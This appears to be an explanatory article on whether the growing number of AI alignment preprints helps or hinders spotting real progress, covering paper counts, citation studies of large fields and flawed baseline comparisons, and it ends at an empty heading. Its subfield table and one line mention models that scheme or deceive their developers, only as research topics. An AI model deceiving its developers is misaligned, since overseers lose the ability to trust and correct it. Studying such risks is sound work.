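# Does the Volume of Alignment Preprints Help or Hinder the Identification of Real Progress?

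## What are alignment method preprints, and how many are there?

AI alignment is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of its practical output consists of methods for training a model, inspecting it, or limiting what it can do. Papers proposing such methods have multiplied since 2023. Most first appear as preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, usually on arXiv, a free online repository that the physicist Paul Ginsparg built in 1991. Someone looking there for the best current way to stop a model from flattering its users will find many candidates, nearly all presented with evidence that they outperform the alternatives. Whether having so many helps or hinders the search depends largely on what anyone has checked before the papers appear.

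### What arXiv checks

An arXiv moderator spends about a minute on a paper that journal referees may take months to review. The moderators are hundreds of volunteers, all specialists in their subjects, and arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day's work as ten papers in about ten minutes. They check whether a paper is in the right subject category and whether professional researchers are likely to want it. If nothing looks wrong, they do nothing and the paper goes online. arXiv can also decline a paper for lacking originality or significance, or for plagiarised or falsified content, but such a short check will mostly catch blatant cases. Moderators don't rerun the code or check whether the authors tested the older method fairly, which is often the most important question about a paper on a new method.

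*moderating principles* (2022), an essay by someone who had moderated arXiv's computational-linguistics section for 22 years, says "There is essentially no quality control." It considers this appropriate because a repository's job is to distribute papers and leave the vetting to others. Ginsparg put it more gently, telling Singh (2025), who studies how AI changes scientific practice, that arXiv's filter is closer to "career review" than to peer review, since an experienced moderator can usually see at a glance whether an author knows the community's literature and methods. This works well for screening out cranks but does little to catch a badly run experiment in a competent-looking paper.

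Many alignment preprints get a proper review later, when their authors submit them to a conference. By then the paper may have been public for months, and other authors may already be building on it.

### What a method is, and what a method paper claims

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or to check whether it does. The most familiar kind is preference training. People (or another model) compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and developers then adjust the language model to make answers like the chosen one more likely. The older method first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then uses its predictions to train the language model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, doesn't need a reward model, and many variants of it have followed.

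Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. To build a simple probe, for example, they feed a model a few thousand true and false statements, record the numbers that pass through one of its layers, and fit a small classifier that tells the two groups apart. If the classifier still works on new kinds of statements, developers might use it to flag answers that the model internally represents as false.

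A safeguard leaves the model unchanged and adds something around it. For instance, a second, smaller model might read every request and draft answer and block those that contain instructions for making a nerve agent.

Papers on all three kinds of method tend to follow one pattern. Researchers name a failure, propose a change, and test it on a handful of models, usually ones whose internals are public so that outsiders can retrain them. They then report that the new method scores higher than one or more existing methods, called baselines, on a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with a scoring rule. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to code the abstracts of 2,182 AI safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 94% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% drew on a system in actual use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety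 and Alignment Research* (2026) finds that alignment papers state their limitations openly more consistently than they meet its other standards, but rarely give their uncertainty in any structured form. So a reader often learns that a result might not carry over to other models, but not how likely that is.

The claim in a typical abstract is therefore only that the new method beat a particular version of an older one on particular models and tests. From here on, "progress" means a method that does its stated job better than the best earlier one on models and tests its authors did not choose. A method paper can suggest such progress but can hardly establish it alone, because its authors chose the models, the tests and the version of the older method.

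### Producing progress and recognising it

More papers could produce more progress, through more attempts and more people trying unlikely ideas. They could also make progress easier or harder to recognise. These two effects are easily confused, but one can occur without the other, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 100 papers a year each propose a method, and that five of the methods are better than anything before them. All five of those papers report a win, and 19 of the other 95 also report one, because of luck or a weak baseline. A reader with time to test 12 of these 24 winners, picked at random, will find 2.5 real improvements on average and has a one in two chance of testing the best method. If the number of papers doubles and the proportions stay the same, there will be ten real improvements among 48 winners. A reader who tests 12 of them will still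 find 2.5 real improvements on average, but the chance of testing the best method falls to one in four.

This assumes that nobody else is testing the methods. If some of the extra papers carefully compare earlier methods, the field can get better at recognizing progress as it produces more papers. The mix of papers matters at least as much as their number, and the number is hard to determine.

### How many safety papers are there?

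The available counts cover all "AI safety" papers, which include work on attacks, benchmarks, theory and some policy as well as alignment methods. The largest count is about a hundred times the smallest.

A conference tracker released in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Silva's study used a similar scheme on 69,290 papers from ten venues: the same three conferences, a fourth general AI conference, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI.

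| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten venues (Silva) | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – | – |

The raw counts for 2025 differ widely, but the shares nearly match, so most of the gap comes from the number of venues covered. Both series jump most sharply between 2023 and 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two projects overlap in ways that make similar results likely. The tracker's three conferences supplied about 60% of Silva's papers for 2025, both projects relied on DeepSeek models, and their four classes are almost identical.

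Data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks English-language research across many fields, imply a much higher total. ETO lists 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation and puts the American share at 21%, which implies a world total of about 56,000. China's figures, 6,772 articles and 12%, imply about the same total. The conference tracker counted 585 over the same six years.

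Part of this difference arises because ETO does not limit its count to three selective conferences, but its definition of safety research probably explains more. ETO found that American safety articles grew by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the tracker's count rose from 9 to 370. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, also from ETO, reports that articles on large language models grew by 886% over the same period. If ETO's safety category consisted mainly of work on aligning language models, it would almost certainly have grown faster in the United States, which has the largest share of safety articles. Instead, the American count for 2019, when few language models were worth aligning, was already about 60% of the count for 2024. The car parts maker Robert Bosch is also among the ten companies with the most articles on ETO's list, which suggests that the category includes much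 engineering work on dependable machines.

Silva tested how much the definition of safety matters by comparing the study's labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from overlapping venues earlier in 2026. Roytburg and Miller's definition included robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability, while Silva's covered only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva's first-stage labels put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. For example, a paper on whether an image classifier still works in fog would correctly be labeled safety under Roytburg and Miller's definition and reliability under Silva's.

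### How far to trust a language model's sorting

Most research teams cannot read 69,290 abstracts by hand, and keyword searches do poorly because "alignment" can refer to lining up two images and "bias" to a statistical quantity. Language models handle such cases much better but make errors of their own, which Silva reports in enough detail to show where a count is uncertain.

The study filtered papers in two stages. In the first, the model kept any paper that might belong to safety or ethics, because a paper dropped at this stage would not be considered again. This left 3,172 safety candidates. In the second, the model used a longer prompt to judge how central the safety concern was to each paper. Removing those that mentioned it only as a side note cut the candidates by nearly a third, to 2,182.

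When a second model, from Google's Gemma family, repeated the first stage on a sample, it agreed with the study's model on 98% of papers. On the second stage the two models agreed on 85%, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.46 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa can be misleading when one label dominates, as it did here, and a measure less affected by this imbalance gave 0.79. One of the study's authors then labelled the disputed papers and agreed with the study's model on 29 of 34 from the second stage, but only 12 of 30 from the first. The other 18 were all papers that the study's model had kept and should have dropped.

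The trend holds despite these problems, since the counts from before and after the second stage rise together. But a figure such as 1,282 could be several hundred higher or lower, depending on how central the safety concern has to be for a paper to count. The checks also miss papers that both models misread in the same way. And a model that sees only the title and abstract classifies papers by how their authors present them. This may inflate the count, because authors have some reason to mention safety in an abstract when reviewers and funders are looking for it.

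### Preprints on arXiv itself

All the conference figures leave out rejected papers, workshop papers and preprints that were never submitted to a conference. The tracker's makers acknowledge that much safety work falls into these groups, but they offer only an experimental trend line for arXiv. arXiv's own statistics don't count alignment papers separately because it has no category for them. arXiv gives each paper one primary category, such as cs.AI (artificial intelligence) or cs.CL (computation and language), so alignment papers are spread across much larger categories.

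The most direct count is an old one, from Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022). In *Understanding AI alignment research*, they gathered 707 alignment papers from arXiv, largely by extending someone else's 2020 list. Their count dropped steeply after 2019 even though the field was growing, so they suspected that they had missed recent work. They trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 papers from other papers that those 707 cited, then ran it over the whole cs.AI category, where it selected 4,621 papers. With these added, the count rose rapidly after 2019 instead of falling.

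That second number is somewhat doubtful. The classifier's AUC was 0.75, meaning that it would score a random alignment paper above a random paper that is merely related 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kirchner and colleagues also chose the cut-off score partly by inspecting individual papers, and a different cut-off would have produced a different total. Their study does show that a hand-made list can miss a large part of a literature, and it predates the growth of 2023 and after.

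Conference acceptances allow a rough estimate for recent years. The three big conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. If safety papers are accepted at about the same rate as others, the 744 accepted in 2025 came from some 2,500 to 3,700 submissions, or roughly 200 to 300 a month. The number of distinct papers is lower because authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference, but the estimate also misses papers that were submitted elsewhere or not at all. A few thousand safety preprints a year, of which only some propose methods, seems a reasonable guess.

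### Who writes them, and about what

Most of these authors work outside the organisations associated with AI safety. The tracker's makers searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model confirm each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 (about 16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that their search missed around a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change these shares much. The safety organisations publish more each year, but everyone else's output has grown faster.

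MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, the most of any group on the list. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46, though the labelling somewhat favoured it, and Google DeepMind led 42. If any affiliation counts, the companies move ahead, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Under ETO's much wider definition, the most prolific institutions are Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and Tsinghua University in China, and India's output grew fastest among the ten leading countries, by 1,481% in five years. A reader who once knew most of the people in the field can no longer rely on that knowledge to help judge a paper.

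The papers are also spread very unevenly over subjects.

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (including preference training) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to judge) | 164 | 113 |
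| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 5 | 3 |

The two columns differ most on adversarial robustness, where Silva put work on narrow vision models in the reliability class, but their overall distributions are similar. Interpretability and alignment training make up almost half of the tracker's papers. The bottom three rows make up 2%, although a model that deceives its developers is among the dangers safety researchers write about most. This may be partly because work on scheming and control often comes out as company reports and forum posts, which neither project counted.

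In Silva's data, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and evaluating them rose from 18% to 60%. Growth has thus been strongest in areas where papers propose a technique and report a score. Volume is a problem in particular subfields. Someone comparing preference training methods has hundreds of papers to read, but could read all the conference papers on model organisms in an afternoon.

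### The flood around them

Alignment papers compete for attention with everything else on arXiv, for which exact submission counts are available. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the post announcing arXiv's limit of two submissions per person per month, lists 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. Most of the later increase came in the final year, as Ginsparg gave Singh a figure of 26,000 for September 2025, which was a record at the time.

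Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London who had an AI agent carry out much of the analysis, found that monthly submissions grew at about 9% a year for three decades before growth sped up. This first happened in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so machine-written text cannot explain it. The expansion of AI research within computer science accounts for this early increase, largely because more people were doing that research. Fields outside computer science kept growing at 8% a year until 2025. A later increase in growth coincides with the spread of AI agents and is largest in mathematics, where submissions doubled within a year.

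Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, misreported a figure from the arXiv announcement, writing that submissions had "sextupled in the computer science category" in two years. The sixfold rise was in cs.AI, one of many categories within computer science, as both Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limit, and 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, state. The other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐. arXiv's overall submission counts also support this reading. If computer science had held even a third of arXiv's submissions in September 2024, a sixfold rise would have taken it past arXiv's total for September 2026.

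Even the correct figure is a poor direct measure of alignment work, because cs.AI also includes papers on planning, reasoning, software agents and much else, and many alignment papers are in other categories. The number of safety papers accepted at the three conferences rose 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2026, with one conference still to come, but that count includes only papers that passed review. No one has measured how fast alignment preprints grew over the same two years.

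## What happens to new ideas when a research field grows large?

Many scientific fields grew quickly long before AI alignment did, and their citation records show where researchers' attention went as the number of papers increased. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. Their data came from the Web of Science, a database that sorts papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology and applied physics. They treated each subject as a field and measured its size by the number of papers published in it each year.

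Chu and Evans predicted that the list of most-cited papers would turn over more slowly as a field grew, and their data support this. One might expect faster turnover, since more papers should mean more chances of an important advance, and a good new idea should draw citations away from older ones.

### How crowding might hold back a good idea

They propose two mechanisms. In one, overloaded reviewers and readers can't weigh each new idea on its merits, so they place it by its relation to papers everybody already knows. Work that is hard to place this way is less likely to be accepted, read or cited. Authors learn this and present their work as an extension of something famous, or choose projects that really are extensions. Each new paper then gives the famous ones another citation.

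The other mechanism is competition among the new ideas. Papers normally rise through cumulative advantage. A paper with a few citations appears in reference lists, where more people find it and cite it. In a small field, this can slowly make an unknown paper one of the most cited. Chu and Evans compare the process to a sandpile. A grain dropped on its own can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand pours down quickly, many small slides run into each other and none gets far. Similarly, if dozens of groups propose fixes for the same problem within a few months, each may attract a small following without any becoming the one that everybody tries.

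Reader overload mainly hurts ideas that look unfamiliar, but crowding among new ideas could also bury plain improvements to familiar methods. This difference matters for alignment because many alignment papers offer such improvements.

### What the citations show

Citations are more unequal in larger fields. The Gini coefficient measures this on a scale from 0, where every paper gets the same number of citations, to 1, where a single paper gets them all. In the largest fields it is about 0.5, as it would be if half the papers got no citations and the other half shared them equally. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% collected 8.6% of citations and the least-cited half collected 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% collected 16.7% and the bottom half slightly over 20%. The bottom half had already fallen to that level when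 the field published 50,000 papers a year, so the top 1%'s later gains came from the share of papers in the middle.

The most-cited papers also keep their places for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's top 50 papers by citations every year and calculated the rank correlation between each year's order and the next. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. They estimate a correlation of 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000.

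This stability arises because papers below the very top are cited less each year. In fields of around 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers receive, on average, as many citations one year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer. At that rate, a paper's yearly citations fall to about 39% of their starting level after five years.

New papers in large fields therefore have a smaller chance of ever reaching the top 0.1%, but the ones that succeed get there sooner. Chu and Evans estimate that a successful paper from 1980 took a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% if its field published 1,000 papers that year, and less than a year if its field published 100,000. Less than a year is too short for people to have found the paper by following reference lists. They probably heard of it some other way, perhaps because its authors were already well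 known, though the citation data can't confirm this.

The table gives their estimates for fields of three sizes. The last three rows use the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the older work it drew on. The bottom row is the share above it multiplied by the number of papers.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of the top 50 | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
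| Median years for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 | – | under 1 |
| Papers with a disruption score above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers in the most disruptive 5% of all science | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number of such papers a year | 88 | 360 | 600 |

Chu and Evans emphasise the falling shares, but the number of highly disruptive papers still rises, from 88 to 600. A field a hundred times larger produces only about seven times as many, and each one is harder to find. A reader picking at random would have to go through about 170 papers to find one, instead of 11. But if the scores mean what they appear to mean, the larger field still generates more new directions, and its difficulty is in recognising them.

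### Is it size or age?

Fields usually grow as they age, so the effects of size and age are easy to confuse. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, acknowledge that their analysis can't directly rule out another explanation. A young field may try various approaches, settle on a fruitful one, and grow because that approach works. A stable list of famous papers would then be a cause of the growth.

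To separate the effect of size from that of time as far as possible, they compared each field with itself at different sizes while adjusting for the calendar year. The correlation between successive top-50 lists then rose by 0.09 for each tenfold increase in papers, about the same as for 15 years of ageing. Without those adjustments, the estimates in the table rise by about 0.25 for each tenfold increase. Adjusting for time and lasting differences between fields therefore removes nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect of size.

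The supplement also has some better evidence that crowding has a real effect, because it follows individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 1%, and about two points less likely to cite one from the bottom half. Newcomers who never learned the older literature can't explain this, because the comparison is between papers by the same author. The field's size when an author entered it mattered far less than its size when the author wrote the paper. The shift is small, though, and other changes during an author's career could have contributed to it.

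### How the disruption index works

The index looks at papers that came out after the one it scores, usually within five years, and sorts them into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of its references but ignore the paper itself. The index is then

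D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose twelve later papers cite a new paper. Nine of them cite none of its references, and three cite at least one. Another eight papers cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is (9 − 3) / (9 + 3 + 8), or 0.3. It ranges from −1, when all the later papers counted cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when all of them cite the new paper and none of its references.

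A paper can score low on disruptiveness and still be important. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, give the scores of two Nobel-winning papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later biologists had little use for the models it replaced. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores −0.22, because people kept citing the theorems it was built on.

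The index may suit method papers particularly badly. Researchers who propose a new way to train a language model often test it against both the current favourite and the method the favourite replaced, and cite both. Such papers count towards B. A method could therefore replace its predecessor almost everywhere and still get a negative score, because researchers were careful to compare their work with both.

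### Has science become less disruptive?

Park and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) calculated the index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences, with the steepest falls in the early decades. Researchers also increasingly cited the most famous 1% of papers, their own earlier work, and older work. Park and colleagues suggest that scientists may be devoting "too much effort to writing and not enough to reading (and thinking)".

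Two of their other findings fit less well with the idea that volume suppresses new work. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant while total output grew sharply. And a larger stock of knowledge in a field went with higher disruption for papers, although it went with lower disruption for patents.

The decline may be largely due to errors in the records. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) noticed that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, since B and R must be zero. The Web of Science data contained 972,161 papers with that score. A bug in the plotting software left these papers out of the original study's charts, but they were still in its averages. The team opened 100 papers that a similar, open database listed as having no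 references, and found that 93 did have some. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues excluded the papers that scored 1, the decline almost vanished.

*Nature* published this critique in August 2026 under a more cautious title, saying that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. The original team replied in the same issue. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), a longer version of their case, showed that the critics' database contained many works that nobody would expect to have references, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. The team also applied the critics' statistical correction to the original data and still found a significant fall of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which they describe as roughly the gap between an average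 paper and a Nobel-winning one.

Both sides can cite the same numbers. A fall of 0.082 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a fifth as large as the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 first reported for the physical and social sciences. The comparison is rough because the correction also adjusts for other changes in how people cite, but it suggests that most of the original decline had causes other than science becoming less disruptive.

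Reference lists have also grown longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). Each extra reference gives later papers another way to count towards R. If R in the example above rose from 8 to 300, the score would drop from 0.3 to about 0.02, even with no change in the twelve papers citing the new work. After adjusting for this and other changes in 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

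*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that this analysis starts in 1995, after the steepest decline, and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references. It lists 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive, most of which report a decline. The three people who wrote the original study also helped to write the list, and many of the listed studies use some version of the same index, so they may share its faults. A few don't use citations, for instance measuring instead how far new car models differ from earlier ones, and these find declines too.

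### Which of the findings on field size survive?

This dispute doesn't affect most of Chu and Evans's findings, because those on Gini coefficients, top-50 lists and the speed at which papers rise don't rely on the disruption index. Their disruption figures come from scores calculated for a 2019 study, which, according to *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025), had already excluded papers without references. Leaving those papers out removes the main problem Holst and colleagues identified.

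Longer reference lists remain a problem, more for one figure than the other. The share of papers with a score above zero depends only on whether F is larger than B, so an increase in R can't change it. Longer lists could still lower this share somewhat, by making it more likely that a later paper cites one of the same references by chance. To rank in the most disruptive 5%, however, a paper needs a score of at least 0.0256, and the paper in the example would fall below that if R rose to 300. Some of the fall from 8.8% to 0.6% may therefore come from how the score is calculated in large fields.

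The evidence on whether AI research fits the theory is mixed. Wu and colleagues list a study by Tang and colleagues that found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, when the field was growing quickly, and one by Cao and Cai that found AI patents became less disruptive over two decades. Wu and colleagues note that the exceptions to the general decline often come from young or fast-changing fields, and alignment is both.

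### Do researchers crowd into fewer topics?

A field can also lose ideas because too few people work on anything unusual. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos looked for this in AI papers on arXiv in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022, first released in 2020). They used a topic model, which infers themes from words that tend to occur together, to measure how evenly the papers were spread over the themes. They found that diversity had stopped growing in the years before their study. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence on later work.

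Klinger and colleagues argue that variety is useful because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Many of the ideas behind deep learning, the method used in today's AI systems, date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, when suitable hardware and data were available. If nobody had kept working on them, researchers would have had less to build on. However, the study predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the range of topics has narrowed since.

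More recent studies have examined whether scientists who use AI tools drift towards the same problems. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covered 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, about 311,000 of which used AI. A language model mapped each paper to a point, placing papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers then drew batches of papers and measured how widely the points in each batch spread. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers, and scientists building on AI papers engaged with one another 22% less than those building on other papers. The AI papers tended to cluster in subjects with plentiful data.

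Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. These individual benefits help explain why people would keep moving into the same areas even if science as a whole would benefit from more variety. The loss of 4.63% is modest, though, and it comes from comparing samples of papers. If scientists using AI publish more, their combined work might still cover more topics than it would have without AI.

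*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) is more favourable to AI. In a sample of over a million publications, papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a score that combines novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools were especially likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new terms. The two studies are compatible, since scientists can each make an unusual combination while all working on the same few well-supplied problems. Because the creativity score includes citations, some of the advantage may also reflect AI's popularity.

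Neither study's findings apply directly to alignment, because Hao and colleagues left out computer science and Ding and colleagues left out preprints. Alignment research is also concentrated, with three of Silva's 19 subfields making up 72% of safety papers. Some concentration is sensible, though, if those subfields are more promising or easier to start on.

### Is alignment large enough for any of this to matter?

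A strict definition of alignment and closely related safety work gives about a thousand conference papers a year, and a broad one gives about nine thousand. The strict count would put the field at the small end of Chu and Evans's range, where the 50 most-cited papers still change a lot and a new paper can climb the ranking gradually. The broad count would put it near the middle. Neither is close to the 100,000 papers a year where the effects are strongest.

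These counts may understate how crowded the field feels to its readers. In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at general machine-learning or language conferences, where many reviewers work on other subjects. The ten conferences in that study accepted 20,160 papers in 2025. In the Web of Science, alignment papers would mostly fall under artificial intelligence, which was already among the ten largest specialised subjects. But someone who works only on detecting deception has few papers to follow. Chu and Evans allow that progress may now happen within these smaller communities, which they can't distinguish in their data.

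Growth alone probably hasn't changed much yet. Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences increased about sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. The supplement's estimate is that the correlation between successive top-50 lists rises by 0.09 for each tenfold increase. If that held here, the correlation would have risen by about 0.08. But the estimate comes from fields that mostly grew over decades, and from data that end in 2014. Ding and colleagues also point out that the Web of Science covers conference papers considerably less well than newer databases, and much alignment research appears at conferences.

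A field's methods can keep improving even if its list of famous papers never changes. Chu and Evans note that a 1976 paper on measuring the amount of protein in a sample has been the most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982. Biologists cite it because they use the technique, and the field has kept advancing. In alignment, a famous method might likewise be cited for years as a baseline for better ones.

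A well-known result isn't necessarily correct. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. If this is typical, a paper could become a standard reference before anyone outside the original team had repeated its main test, and the mechanisms that Chu and Evans describe would help keep it one.

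How easily people can test an idea probably matters as much as how crowded the field is. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds Chu and Evans's account plausible but makes an exception for tools that a single researcher or small laboratory can check. Its examples are deep learning and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which spread quickly through large fields because people could see for themselves that they worked.

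Much of the work in alignment's most crowded areas is easy to test, at least in part. A team with modest computing resources can try a new preference training method on a small open model and drop it if it doesn't help. Testing whether a method would stop a highly capable model from deceiving its developers is much harder, but far fewer papers address that question. Interpretability is more worrying because it has more papers than any other subfield, and researchers may struggle to tell whether an explanation of a model's inner workings is right. If crowding protects weak ideas anywhere in alignment, interpretability is a likely place for it to happen.

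No one appears to have published a citation analysis of the alignment literature that could settle this question. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and deliberately left out citations and arXiv preprints. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) tracks which terms occur together in titles and abstracts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, do use citations, for 106,622 conference papers. They find that knowledge now spreads faster in all five AI subfields they compare, but alignment isn't one of them.

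A researcher could do much of the missing work with existing data by linking a list of safety papers, such as Silva's, to an open citation database and finding the 50 most cited papers for each year. Preprints would take more effort because citations to one paper may be split between its arXiv and conference versions. There are also too few early papers to show whether a good one used to take nine years to reach the top, as Silva found only 34 safety papers from 2020.

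## Why do papers report gains that later comparisons do not find?

The people who write a method paper choose the models, the tests and the baseline. They also decide how carefully to tune each method, how often to run it and which results to report. Any of these choices can make a new method look better when it is not, usually without anyone intending to mislead. When researchers in several areas of machine learning repeated such comparisons on equal terms, much of the reported progress shrank or disappeared.

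### A badly tuned baseline

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Authors may spend months tuning their own method but take the baseline's settings from an old paper. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found this problem in work on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many papers compared a new optimizer with the standard one, AdamW, run at a learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, the same speedup that several papers had reported for their new optimizers.

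Giving both methods the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because different methods can work best with different settings. One setting, weight decay, works best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and at about 0.1 for AdamW.

A weak baseline can also spread from paper to paper. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) describes a case in metric learning, which trains a model to place images of the same thing close together. Papers in the field reported very low scores for two classic methods. Some of these scores apparently came from a 2016 implementation that used a tiny part of the information in each batch of training data and set one parameter to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of rerunning the old methods. A widely cited 2017 paper also ran its method on a newer network than its competitors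 had used. Before any training on the task, the newer network scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the older one.

### A lucky run

Chance affects a model's score both during training and when the model answers test questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest in which each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, scores varied by up to 15 points. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

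Those models were already trained, and retraining adds more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy varied more between these runs than it did with any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. But the model reasoned in the same language every time, so the number of runs a study needs depends on what it measures. Repeated runs can also be misleading. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found a software fault that made runs with different seeds give identical results, which looks like perfect reliability.

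Many papers on preference training use another language model to judge answers, which adds more noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated the smallest gain that such benchmarks can reliably distinguish from the effects of changing the judge or the questions. It ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median gain in 60 published comparisons was 0.28. Most of the 60 used benchmarks that Anand had not measured, but 17 used MT-Bench, which Anand had measured, and all 17 gains were too small for that benchmark to detect reliably. Some of those gains may still be real. Only about a fifth of the papers stated whether the evaluation had been repeated, and fewer than half reported any uncertainty.

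### The best of 20 tries

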